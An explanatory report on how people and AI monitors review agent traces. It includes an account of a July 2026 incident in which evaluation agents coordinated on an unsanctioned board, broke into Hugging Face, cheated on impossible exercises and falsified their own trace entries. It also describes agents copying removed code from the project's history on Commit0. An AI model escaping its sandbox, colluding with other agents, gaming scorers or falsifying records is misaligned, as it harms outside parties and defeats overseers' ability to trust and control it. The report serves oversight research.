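All of these scores use human judgement as the correct answer. Three experts spent a total of 84.3 hours labelling Who&When, or about 27 minutes per failure. TRAIL's annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per trace, for which they were paid $12.66. Both tasks took about three times as long as the ten minutes assumed earlier for routine sampling. At 30 minutes each, 6,000 traces would take 3,000 hours. Unlike routine reviewers, the annotators had to explain or categorise each error, but they were also specialists.

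The experts who labeled Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels, depending on the person. They discussed these cases until they agreed, but the agreed labels could still be wrong. TRAIL describes agreement among its annotators as high, based on a separate set of 63 traces. Kirgis's team and the Amazon team agreed on 41 of 50 airline tasks. They would have agreed on about 25 by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement was 0.64.

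Annotators also overlook errors, and a model that correctly reports one of these is marked down. *AgentCompass* (2025), which presents a tool for analysing agents' work, therefore used TRAIL partly to look for valid errors that TRAIL's annotators had missed.

Another weakness is that whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, while annotators usually have only the log of what it did. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues in its title that someone has to run the alternative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends rerunning the same task with a different agent or environment. A missing permission, for example, can make a correct action look like a mistake. If the evidence fits several causes, the right verdict is "unresolved", but neither benchmark's main score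 rewards that answer.

### Hodoscope and unusual clusters of actions

A scanner needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. Hodoscope, an open-source tool from 2026, instead helps people spot behaviour that nobody thought to look for. An AI model summarises each action in general terms, leaving out details such as file names. Software then converts the summaries into points on a map, with similar actions close together. When a user compares two groups of traces, for example from two models that did the same tasks, the map highlights areas where one group has many more points. The user can click a point to read the original action and the steps around it.

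Hodoscope's developers used it on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the testers have removed from a real project. The map showed a cluster of version-history commands peculiar to the model MiniMax M2.5. The testers had left the original code in the project's history, and the agent had copied it back. Claude Opus had used the same shortcut. MiniMax's score fell considerably after the testers closed the loophole.

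The developers leave the final verdict to a person because they found that AI monitors often accepted an agent's sophisticated excuse for cheating. They have published some of the tool's discoveries but no detection rate, so nobody knows how much it misses. The tool relies on differences between groups, so a shortcut that every model used equally often would not stand out, and neither would a single bad action. The deletion in the finance folder would be one among hundreds of legitimate deletions, and the summary might well omit the file name that an accountant would have recognised.

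### Reviewing the model's report

With any of these tools, the person reviews the model's account of the trace, and the earlier difficulties recur. A reviewer may misunderstand the account, just as Magentic-UI's users misread its summaries. The model also chooses which traces people see, so they don't see traces with problems it fails to notice. And a reviewer who has found the model reliable may stop checking it, as people did with the automated aid in the flight simulator.

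Requiring evidence for each statement makes checking easier. Dubois and colleagues advise developers to have scanners cite the relevant part of the trace, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't there. Vineis and colleagues' method produces a report that must cite a line in the trace whenever it marks a requirement as met, and ordinary software rejects entries without valid support. Human raters found explanations based on these reports more faithful and more complete than those a model wrote directly from the trace.

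Citations help reviewers catch false statements more than omissions. A model could summarise the finance-folder run as "The agent checked that no program had the files open and then deleted 140 old exports." The reviewer could follow the citations to the check in step 5 and the deletion in step 6 without learning that the accounting program needed one of the files.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a way to keep responsibility clear by storing the model's proposed explanation separately from the verdict a person has signed. A minor failure can keep its automated label for use in overall statistics. In the author's own process for checking test tasks, however, software could gather evidence but could not decide whether the task or the agent was at fault. This arrangement shows who made a decision, but a person can still sign without reading the trace.

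### Checking what the model misses

Measuring a model's miss rate convincingly requires many bad traces that people found without its help. Sonnet 4.5 missed only one of the 25 faulty airline tasks, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.1 to 20 percent. Even if a model catches all of 60 bad traces, its miss rate could still be as high as 5 percent by the rule of three.

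If one trace in 1,000 is bad, people would have to read about 60,000 random traces to find 60 bad ones. At 30 minutes each, that is 30,000 hours. Dubois and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this work. A team can label only the traces that pass a broad filter, such as all those with internet use, or write artificial examples of the problem. If one in 100 filtered traces is bad, 6,000 are enough. However, the team would miss any bad traces the filter excludes, and artificial examples cover only problems that someone has imagined.

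The team also has to repeat the check when it changes the scanner's instructions or the model behind it. Having a second model read the same traces does not replace this check. Disagreements between models are a good way to find doubtful cases, but agreement is weaker evidence because models can share mistakes. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 repeated at least six of Sonnet 4.5's nine false alarms, judging by the researchers' labels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that combining several automated readers does not by itself make their explanations reliable.

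### A flawed reader of everything

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that someone must evaluate the evaluator, then evaluate that check, and so on without end. They reply that an imperfect reader can still give valuable information at a reasonable cost. They also argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a trace is much easier than carrying out a long task. The results partly fit this argument, because a scanner recognised refusals almost perfectly while models did badly at TRAIL's open-ended search for errors.

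The arithmetic also favours the flawed reader when people can read only a small share of traces. Suppose that the model flags no more traces than people have time for. Having the model read first then finds more problems than random sampling if:

d × h₁ > s × h₂

Here *d* is the model's detection rate, *s* is the share of all traces that people could read at random, *h₁* is the share of bad traces in the flagged queue that people recognise, and *h₂* is the share they recognise in the random sample.

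Suppose 100 of 100,000 traces are bad and reviewers have time to read 3,000. If they pick traces at random and recognise 80 percent of the bad ones they see, they will find two or three. If a poor model reads all the traces first, catching only 30 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest, the reviewers will get 30 bad traces and 999 harmless ones. Even if they are less careful with this queue and recognise only half of the bad traces in it, they will find 15. On these assumptions, the model would be worth using as long as it caught more than about 5 percent of bad traces.

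The inequality has to hold for each kind of problem separately. If the model never recognises a certain kind, *d* is zero for that kind, and even a small random sample is better. In the example, the flagged traces take up only about a third of the reviewers' time. They could spend the rest on 1,971 randomly chosen traces that the model passed. On average, they would find about one more bad trace, perhaps of a kind that the model cannot detect.

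## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: what reviewers saw and missed

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises that measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board they improvised on a shared internal server. About 700 of these took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that most of the attackers were looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the exercises, so they could make cheating look like a genuine solution. Many had exercises that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 exercises have never been solved by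 any model, and 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

OpenAI's staff received several warnings while agents were still running, and outside investigators later reconstructed the attack from the traces. The account of the warnings comes from OpenAI's own technical report, which nobody outside the company has fully checked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists OpenAI's safeguards and response among the subjects the inquiry did not cover in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

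### The warnings

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
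| 5 July | Heavy agent traffic had knocked out the server. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They took the server offline, closed the security hole and switched to a rebuilt server |
| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the server | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
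| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside OpenAI | They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation |

In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) summarises this history as OpenAI missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. These failures need different remedies. Staff can fail to detect a problem, detect it but misjudge what it means, or judge it correctly but lack the authority to act.

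### Failures of detection

OpenAI failed to detect the intrusion while it was happening. Its timeline lists no alert between 5 and 19 July. In that time, agents reached the internet again within a day of the restart, set up a new message board that afternoon, and extracted the first confidential data from Hugging Face on 11 July. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, unaware that its agents were responsible, asked the company as a customer whether its own data was affected.

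OpenAI's monitor for reading its agents' traces had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research evaluations. Reviewers could therefore learn nothing about these agents from the small queue of alerts described earlier.

Even a small random sample would probably have included a relevant trace. If the evaluation involved 50,000 runs, the 1,200 agents that used the board would make up 2.4 percent of them, and by the formula given earlier, a random sample of 124 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A sample taken early would have had a lower chance, because most of these agents joined after the first day.

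A reviewer who reached the right passage would have easily understood it. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one continued, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it." But many of the traces were millions of tokens long. Reading 124 traces of two million tokens each would take about 13,000 hours, so sampling would have helped only if reviewers could also search within each trace.

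The agents did not report the problem themselves. In about 1,300 traces, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did.

### Failures of interpretation

On 27 June, the security tool raised an alert, and responders correctly identified both the evaluation behind it and the message board. They then advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but agents in a hacking test can be expected to probe networks, so the alert had a plausible innocent explanation. It resembled the benign triggers that analysts in security operations centres see constantly. The message board was harder to explain innocently, because the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

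By 5 July, two groups at OpenAI had seen agents communicating, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or recognise the importance of the communication. OpenAI does not say why the earlier findings did not reach them. The leaders treated the incident as a security hole in the server. Their staff closed it within two days, and the rebuild also erased the messages.

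The repair was reasonable for the problem they had identified, but it didn't change the agents' behaviour. The research model behind most of the later attack was being trained while the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI found that its training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. On 8 July, agents running that model found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. A reviewer who had connected the three earlier warnings would have had reason to expect this.

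### Who could stop the evaluation

It's less clear whether anyone lacked the authority to act. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" on 27 June that there was no need to stop, which suggests that the decision may have belonged to someone else, but it does not say who. The company now plans to clarify who may pause or end an activity when agents behave in ways it did not intend, so the rules were probably unclear.

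*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times article about two employees who emailed executives, concerned that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during tests. According to the newspaper, executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures. The newspaper had seen messages and spoken to the employees, whom it did not name. Their warning was about monitoring in general, so it doesn't show that executives knew about the message board. If the account is accurate, anyone who wanted to halt a test may have had to argue against a release date as well as make a case about safety.

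OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Those signals are easier to recognise now that the outcome is known. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff reviewed in May, June and July. The decision on 27 June looks careless if there were five, but more like the ordinary result of a crowded queue if there were 5,000 and nearly all were harmless. The incident therefore cannot provide a miss rate for OpenAI's reviewers, let alone for reviewers elsewhere.

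### What the new monitoring plan would change

OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of reasoning text and actions to the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company aims to eventually cover all uses of models connected to tools. The monitors check for signs of behavior such as deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around security.

Under the plan, the system should also notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to halt a whole class of evaluations, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page.

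The rule on pausing may matter more than the monitors. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show the alert was false to continue, which would have been difficult after they had confirmed the message board existed. OpenAI's plan names unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible trigger for escalation.

The deadlines might also have limited the damage on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents gained access to 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. If OpenAI had met both 30-minute deadlines, it would have decided to pause by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents gained that access. But carrying out the decision would also have taken time, and OpenAI didn't finish blocking new runs until 20 July.

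OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since agents had been online for about three days by then and described their intentions openly. But OpenAI has already studied this attack, and it acknowledges that hindsight has improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour in old traces. A monitor adjusted using hindsight may do less well on other kinds of behaviour. The claim also depends on informative reasoning text, and OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, writes less of it.

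Paging staff is only useful if they can respond properly, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for the monitor. If a five-day evaluation had 48,800 harmless runs and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, staff would get about ten false pages a day, which would take up to five hours to investigate at 30 minutes each. At 1 percent, they would get almost 100 a day, which would take up to 49 hours. The company would then have to keep pausing its research, hire more people or let staff dismiss pages more quickly.

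### Reconstructing the attack

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR spent six days over three visits at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI did not pay them but provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The material consisted of about 1,300 traces and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR describes most of the traces as very long, often many millions of tokens. Assuming two million tokens each, and the same reading speed and word count per token as before, the time needed to read them all is:

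1,300 × 2,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ÷ 60 ≈ 135,000 hours

That is about 68 years of full-time work for one person. If the three investigators had read for 12 hours a day for their six days, they could have finished two traces in total. The total reading time could be lower if the traces repeat a lot of text, or higher because many exceeded two million tokens.

The investigators therefore had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They asked these analysts twelve questions about every trace, such as whether an agent had attacked Hugging Face or tried to deceive people. For each part of a trace, the analysts listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other analysts followed up the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators also read many messages themselves, along with passages chosen mostly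 by the analysts. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed them to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to run 2.6 billion tokens through the system once in under seven minutes.

### How the choice of traces affected the findings

The investigators did not start with all 1,300 traces.

| Visit | Traces available | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | They got an early picture of the attack but could not tell how much was missing |
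| 5–6 August | About 285 | They found that these traces contained only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They identified the authors of nearly all messages and discovered falsified entries |

OpenAI had selected the first 285 traces by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find attackers quickly, but it misses activity that nobody yet knows to search for. To measure how much was missed, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the traces in which agents had written them. They found the traces for only three of 15 messages about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the selection held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

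This resembles the auditors' check for unrecorded sales, and it worked because the board was a record separate from the traces. For the final visit, OpenAI provided nearly every trace that mentioned the board. The investigators repeated the test with 100 random messages and this time traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

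The analysts made errors that the investigators overlooked for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported differences between two sets of traces that did not exist. An early search for deception missed entries that agents had falsified in their own traces, and the investigators discovered the falsification only on the last visit. METR expects that other errors remain.

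Some mistakes were matters of judgement. One of OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it a routine diagnostic test. The analyst that described this did not say clearly that the label was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Both analysts tended to accept the attackers' point of view.

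GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were relying on it to report on misconduct by copies of itself. They saw no sign that it lied but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

Checking the analysts' work was difficult because short extracts made little sense on their own. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", a request for ideas from an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a joint project, but it was part of an agent's name.

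The AI analysts greatly reduced the amount of reading, but they still produced well over a thousand pages of reports, too much for three people to check. At an assumed 500 words a page, one person would need about 35 hours to read a thousand pages, a large part of the time available. On the last visit, the investigators had too little time to read or use much of the analysis for three of the twelve questions.

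### False and missing entries

At least 96 of the traces, about 7 percent, contained entries that agents had falsified. Those that METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents falsified entries to convince an automated scorer that they had solved their exercises properly, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people. The scorer did not read the traces, so falsifying them was unnecessary.

The 7 percent figure is probably an underestimate, because the search for falsified entries missed several known cases. METR found no subtle or extensive falsification, but a successful attempt might leave no evidence.

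OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This seems to contradict METR's finding. The two may be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after the system recorded it, because METR found no successful changes of that kind either. The false entries were already false when the system recorded them, so a check for later changes would not have detected any of them.

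Most traces were also missing a small amount of activity, and the collection as a whole covered a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the board. The traces had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours, which could easily put two events in the wrong order.

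### Whether people could have done it alone

Despite these problems, METR thinks a similar inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The alternative was to read a tiny fraction of the traces, and the first 285 had shown that even a larger selection could mislead. METR also believes a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written more useful reports. METR is less confident in its understanding of this attack than of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

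Many incidents are simpler. An agent erased PocketOS's database with a single command, and one person could probably read the trace of such a run without help. The Hugging Face investigation is evidence about what happens when hundreds of agents work together for days, so a company with one faulty run may not need AI analysts.

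## Which training and working practices improve review

Organisations can train reviewers, test them and change how they work, but little direct evidence shows which of these helps. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained reviewers of AI agents and then measured whether they caught more errors. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators, airport checkpoints, hospitals and office email, and applies to traces only by analogy.

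The closest recent studies look at how people check an AI system's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers a coding agent that produced correct code, a silent defect that passed the automated checks, or a visible failure. They tracked participants through surface-level checking, proper evaluation, detection and a successful fix. A reviewer who only does surface-level checks needs different training from one who finds a defect but can't fix it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple ways of helping people judge answers from an AI system that they knew was right most of the time. None helped overall, though people did better on the system's wrong answers when they saw arguments for both options.

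### Telling people about bias and giving them practice

The simplest training is to teach reviewers that people tend to trust machines too much. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested this kind of training in a flight simulation in 2000. People who learned about automation bias were less likely to follow wrong advice from an automated aid, but they missed as many events that the aid failed to report as people without the training did. A trace reviewer with the same training might question more of a monitor's alerts but still pass bad traces that the monitor didn't flag.

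Longer courses may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model after completing 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received only correct advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

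The alternative is for reviewers to practice on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and to get feedback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on such cases. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial process, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some of them to failures of the automated aid during training. These participants later checked more of the information behind the aid's advice, though not all of it.

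In 2015, Morewedge and colleagues compared the two kinds of training. Participants either watched a video about common biases in judgement or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback.

| Training | Reduction in bias immediately | Reduction at least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Video | at least 19% | at least 19% |
| Game with practice and feedback | at least 32% | at least 24% |

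Practice worked better, but much of its advantage had disappeared after two months. The researchers measured bias with test questions, and a person who scores well on those may still miss a bad step in a trace.

A large field study gives reason to be more cautious about training. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to about 19,500 employees of a US health system. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course were no less likely to click. Those who received instruction immediately after clicking had a later failure rate only about 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained colleagues. In about three-quarters of training sessions, the employee spent a minute or less on the material, so the study is weak evidence about practice that people take seriously. It suggests that organisations have to set aside working time for such practice.

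### How seeded cases work

A seeded case is a known problem that someone plants in the review queue to train reviewers or measure their performance. Airports have used this method for decades under the name threat image projection. As screeners examine X-rays of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, or shows a complete image of a bag that doesn't exist. Screeners who report the planted item learn that it was artificial, and those who clear the bag learn that they missed it. The software records each result so that supervisors can see which types of item each screener misses.

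A similar programme for decision traces might work as follows:

1. Choose a type of failure, such as an agent that deletes files outside its instructions.
2. Copy a harmless trace and alter it, or run an agent in an isolated test environment until it fails in the chosen way.
3. Ask someone who knows the subject to confirm that a reviewer could recognise the problem.
4. Place the trace at a random point in the queue, and record its identity where reviewers can't see it.
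5. Reveal the answer as soon as the reviewer decides, before anyone halts a live system or opens an investigation.
6. Record hits and misses, along with how often the reviewer reports ordinary traces, because someone who reported everything would catch every seeded case.

Step 3 affects what the score means. Most reviewers would miss the problem in the finance-folder trace because they lack the knowledge to recognize it, so telling them to concentrate harder wouldn't help.

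The best airport evidence comes from using planted threat images to measure the effect of training. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter reported in 2007 that screeners who practised on a computer programme adapted to their ability later detected more planted threats at work, including types they had not practised on. This is good evidence that practice carries over to the job, but weaker evidence that the planted images themselves improved detection, because the screeners had also trained separately.

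Seeding should itself improve detection somewhat. If one trace in 1,000 is bad and one in 50 is seeded, the reviewer meets a problem about 20 times as often as without seeding, which should weaken the prevalence effect. But the measured detection rate then applies to a queue that contains seeded cases. If the organisation stops planting them, detection of real problems may fall, and it will have no measurement to show the drop.

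### What a score of 12 out of 40 means

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 40 seeded cases. The estimated detection rate is 30 percent, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the uncertainty:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

A reviewer who catches 12 of 40 errors has a catch rate of 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 18 to 45 percent. A colleague who catches 18 of 40 appears much better, at 45 percent, but the interval for the difference runs from roughly 6 points in the first reviewer's favour to 36 points in the colleague's, so a manager shouldn't rank the two on this evidence.

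More seeded cases would help, but collecting them takes time. A reviewer who reads 30 traces a day, one in 50 of them seeded, needs about 67 working days to see 40 seeded cases. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 320 cases, or more than two years. A team of ten could collect that many in under three months, so seeded cases are more useful for measuring a team than an individual. Anthropic's test of permission prompts gave each tester only one planted command, too few to measure any one person's ability. Across all 1,053 testers, though, the refusal rate was 13.6 percent, with a narrow interval of about 12 to 16 percent.

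Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose that when a reviewer misses a seeded case, which they call a canary, the miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is weak evidence, because even a reviewer who detects 80 percent of problems misses one in five. Three misses in a row are stronger evidence, because that reviewer would miss three in a row less than 1 percent of the time, while one who detects only 30 percent would do so 34 percent of the time.

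### When reviewers recognise the test

Reviewers may learn what seeded cases look like. The altered step may be written in a slightly different style, the customer names may repeat, or the times may not fit the rest of the log. A reviewer who notices these signs can search for them instead of for misconduct, and the reviewer's score on seeded cases will rise while detection of real misconduct stays the same or falls. Even a well-disguised case becomes useless as a test once colleagues have discussed it.

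An organisation can check whether reviewers can recognise seeded cases by asking other people to sort a mixture of seeded cases and real bad traces. If those people can reliably tell them apart, so can the reviewers. The organisation can also compare reviewers' scores on familiar and new types of case. A high score on familiar types and a low one on new types would suggest that reviewers have memorised the test. The best check is to compare scores on seeded cases with how often reviewers caught real problems that a second reader or a later incident revealed, though there may be few of these.

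Mitchell and colleagues point out that seeded cases are also a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the scores to decide promotions, which would give reviewers a strong reason to learn how to do well on the seeded cases in particular. Reporting scores only for whole teams would reduce that incentive, but individuals would get less feedback.

### A burst of practice before rare cases

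Wolfe and colleagues found in the laboratory that a short period of searching with many targets and full feedback can make people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. They repeated the test in 2013 with 125 newly trained US airport screeners. The screeners first searched three sets of simulated bags in which threats were rare, then a set in which half of the bags contained a threat, and then another set with rare threats. They detected more threats in the last set than in the first three. Everyone followed the same order, so practice could account for part of the gain.

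The burst probably works mainly by getting people to report on less evidence, so it also produces more false reports. In the signal-detection model described earlier, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5 whose criterion falls from 0.75 to 0.25 detects 84 percent of bad traces instead of 69 percent, but falsely reports 6.7 percent of harmless traces instead of 2.3 percent. If one trace in 1,000 is bad, each additional detection comes with about 290 additional false reports. That could be worthwhile before a review of database deletions, where a miss is very harmful, but not for a queue of minor rule violations.

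Practising on twenty full traces at ten minutes each would take more than three hours, so a daily practice burst would have to use short extracts. An extract shows the reviewer where to look, unlike a real trace, and nobody appears to have tested whether practice on extracts improves review of full traces.

### What a second reader adds

Hospitals in several countries have two people read each breast-screening image. If two trace reviewers each detect 54 percent of problems independently, at least one of them will detect 79 percent:

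1 − (1 − 0.54)² ≈ 0.79

Reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases. A team can measure this overlap with seeded cases. Suppose the first reviewer catches 12 of 40 seeded cases and the second catches 14, with 8 caught by both. Together they catch 18, or 45 percent. If their misses were independent, they would be expected to catch about 55 percent.

The two people must also judge separately. In the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, crews of two were as likely as individuals to overlook events that the automated aid hadn't reported. People working side by side may each assume that the other is checking.

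Organisations that use two readers usually report how often they agree, but a high rate of agreement can mean very little when problems are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 traces and each reports 20, with only 5 in common. They agree on 970 traces, or 97 percent. Since both pass nearly everything, they would agree on about 96 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

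The result is about 0.23, where 1 is complete agreement, so the two reviewers have quite different ideas of what counts as a problem.

Having a second person read the same traces doubles the hours, and reviewers may find more bad traces by spending that time differently. In a sample of 3,000 traces with three bad ones, one reader with a 54 percent detection rate finds 1.6 on average, and two independent readers find 2.4. If the second person instead reads a different 3,000 traces that also contain three bad ones, the pair finds 3.2. Double reading therefore suits actions so serious that a company wants to check each one, and small samples used to measure how much reviewers miss.

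### Breaks and shorter shifts

EU aviation rules normally let a screener review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes on something else. The evidence for a limit that short is mixed. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners work through simulated baggage for an hour and found no clear decline in detection.

A much larger trial, by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues in 2016, involved about 1.2 million women at 46 breast-screening centres in England. Two readers normally examined each batch of images in the same order. In half of the batches, the second reader reversed the order, so that any drop in attention towards the end would affect different cases for each reader. The cancer detection rate was almost the same either way, at 0.88 and 0.87 percent. Fatigue within a batch was apparently too small for the change to matter.

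These results suggest that strict time limits are a low priority for experts who work at their own pace, but more important for people who watch an agent live. A 20-minute limit would also suit traces badly, because it allows time for two short traces, but a reviewer would have to hand a longer one to a colleague who hadn't read the beginning. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, changes of task and shared shifts for long-running work, but they have not tested any of these on people who oversee agents.

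### Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict

If reviewers see a monitor's verdict first, they may look only for reasons to agree with it. An organisation can require them to record their own judgement before they see the verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 participants, along with other designs meant to make people think, such as a delay before the AI's advice appeared. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

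Having reviewers give a provisional answer before they see the AI's can make them stubborn. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined images with AI assistance. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

The main drawback for trace review is that the reviewer has to read the trace without the monitor's help, which loses most of the time the monitor was supposed to save. The method also fails if every trace in the queue comes from an alert, since the reviewer already knows the monitor flagged each one. Mixing in unflagged traces would hide which ones were flagged and would also help estimate how many problems the monitor misses.

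### Fewer alerts, with better explanations

The simplest way to send fewer alerts is to raise the monitor's threshold, but the monitor then misses more dangerous actions. In Turan's collection of mostly difficult actions, the automated guard had to flag nearly all of the safe actions to catch every dangerous one. Another approach is to confine the agent to an isolated environment, or sandbox, so that its actions don't need approval. Anthropic describes this as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

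A less obvious drawback of better explanations is that they can lead reviewers to rely on wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's answer to consult. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The study also looked at cases where doctor and model disagreed, and at whether the doctors judged that a source cited by the model supported its answer.

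| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong, model was right: doctor switched | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right, model was wrong: doctor held firm | 92% | 35% |

The doctors had all committed to an answer first, but this didn't stop them from abandoning correct answers. The supporting sources were not randomly assigned, so answers with and without them may have differed in other ways. If the citations caused the difference, they helped in 43 percent of the disagreements where the model was right and did harm in 57 percent of those where it was wrong. The benefit outweighs the harm only if the model is right in more than 57 percent of disagreements.

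A monitor whose alerts are correct 1 percent of the time is far below that level, so its persuasive explanations would mostly lead reviewers to report harmless traces. Explanations that link to particular lines without arguing for a verdict might do less harm, though such links hardly changed accuracy in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

### How reviewers lose their skill

All of these practices assume that reviewers can recognise an error when they look carefully. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers gradually lose this ability by doing the job, which they describe as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is happening, yet they must still step in when it fails, which tends to happen in the hardest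 cases.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found a growth 28.4 percent of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so differences between patients or workloads could explain part of the fall.

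People who learn a task with an AI system may never acquire the skill. In the user study in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), some participants built a website feature with an agent that wrote the code, and others used a chatbot but had to write the code themselves. The agent's users did better on the first task but understood their code less well, and they did no better when they had to extend it. They still preferred the agent. Junior staff learn by doing the routine work that companies now automate. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that if AI handles all basic log analysis, security firms will lose the work that trains their future experts. An expert quoted by Scientific American (2026) has the same concern about programming, accounting and law.

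These findings concern people who do a task with AI help. Reading an agent's traces plausibly has the same effect, but this still needs testing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't be expected to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and because agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. They also describe a possible vicious circle in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agents learn to produce summaries that are easy to approve.

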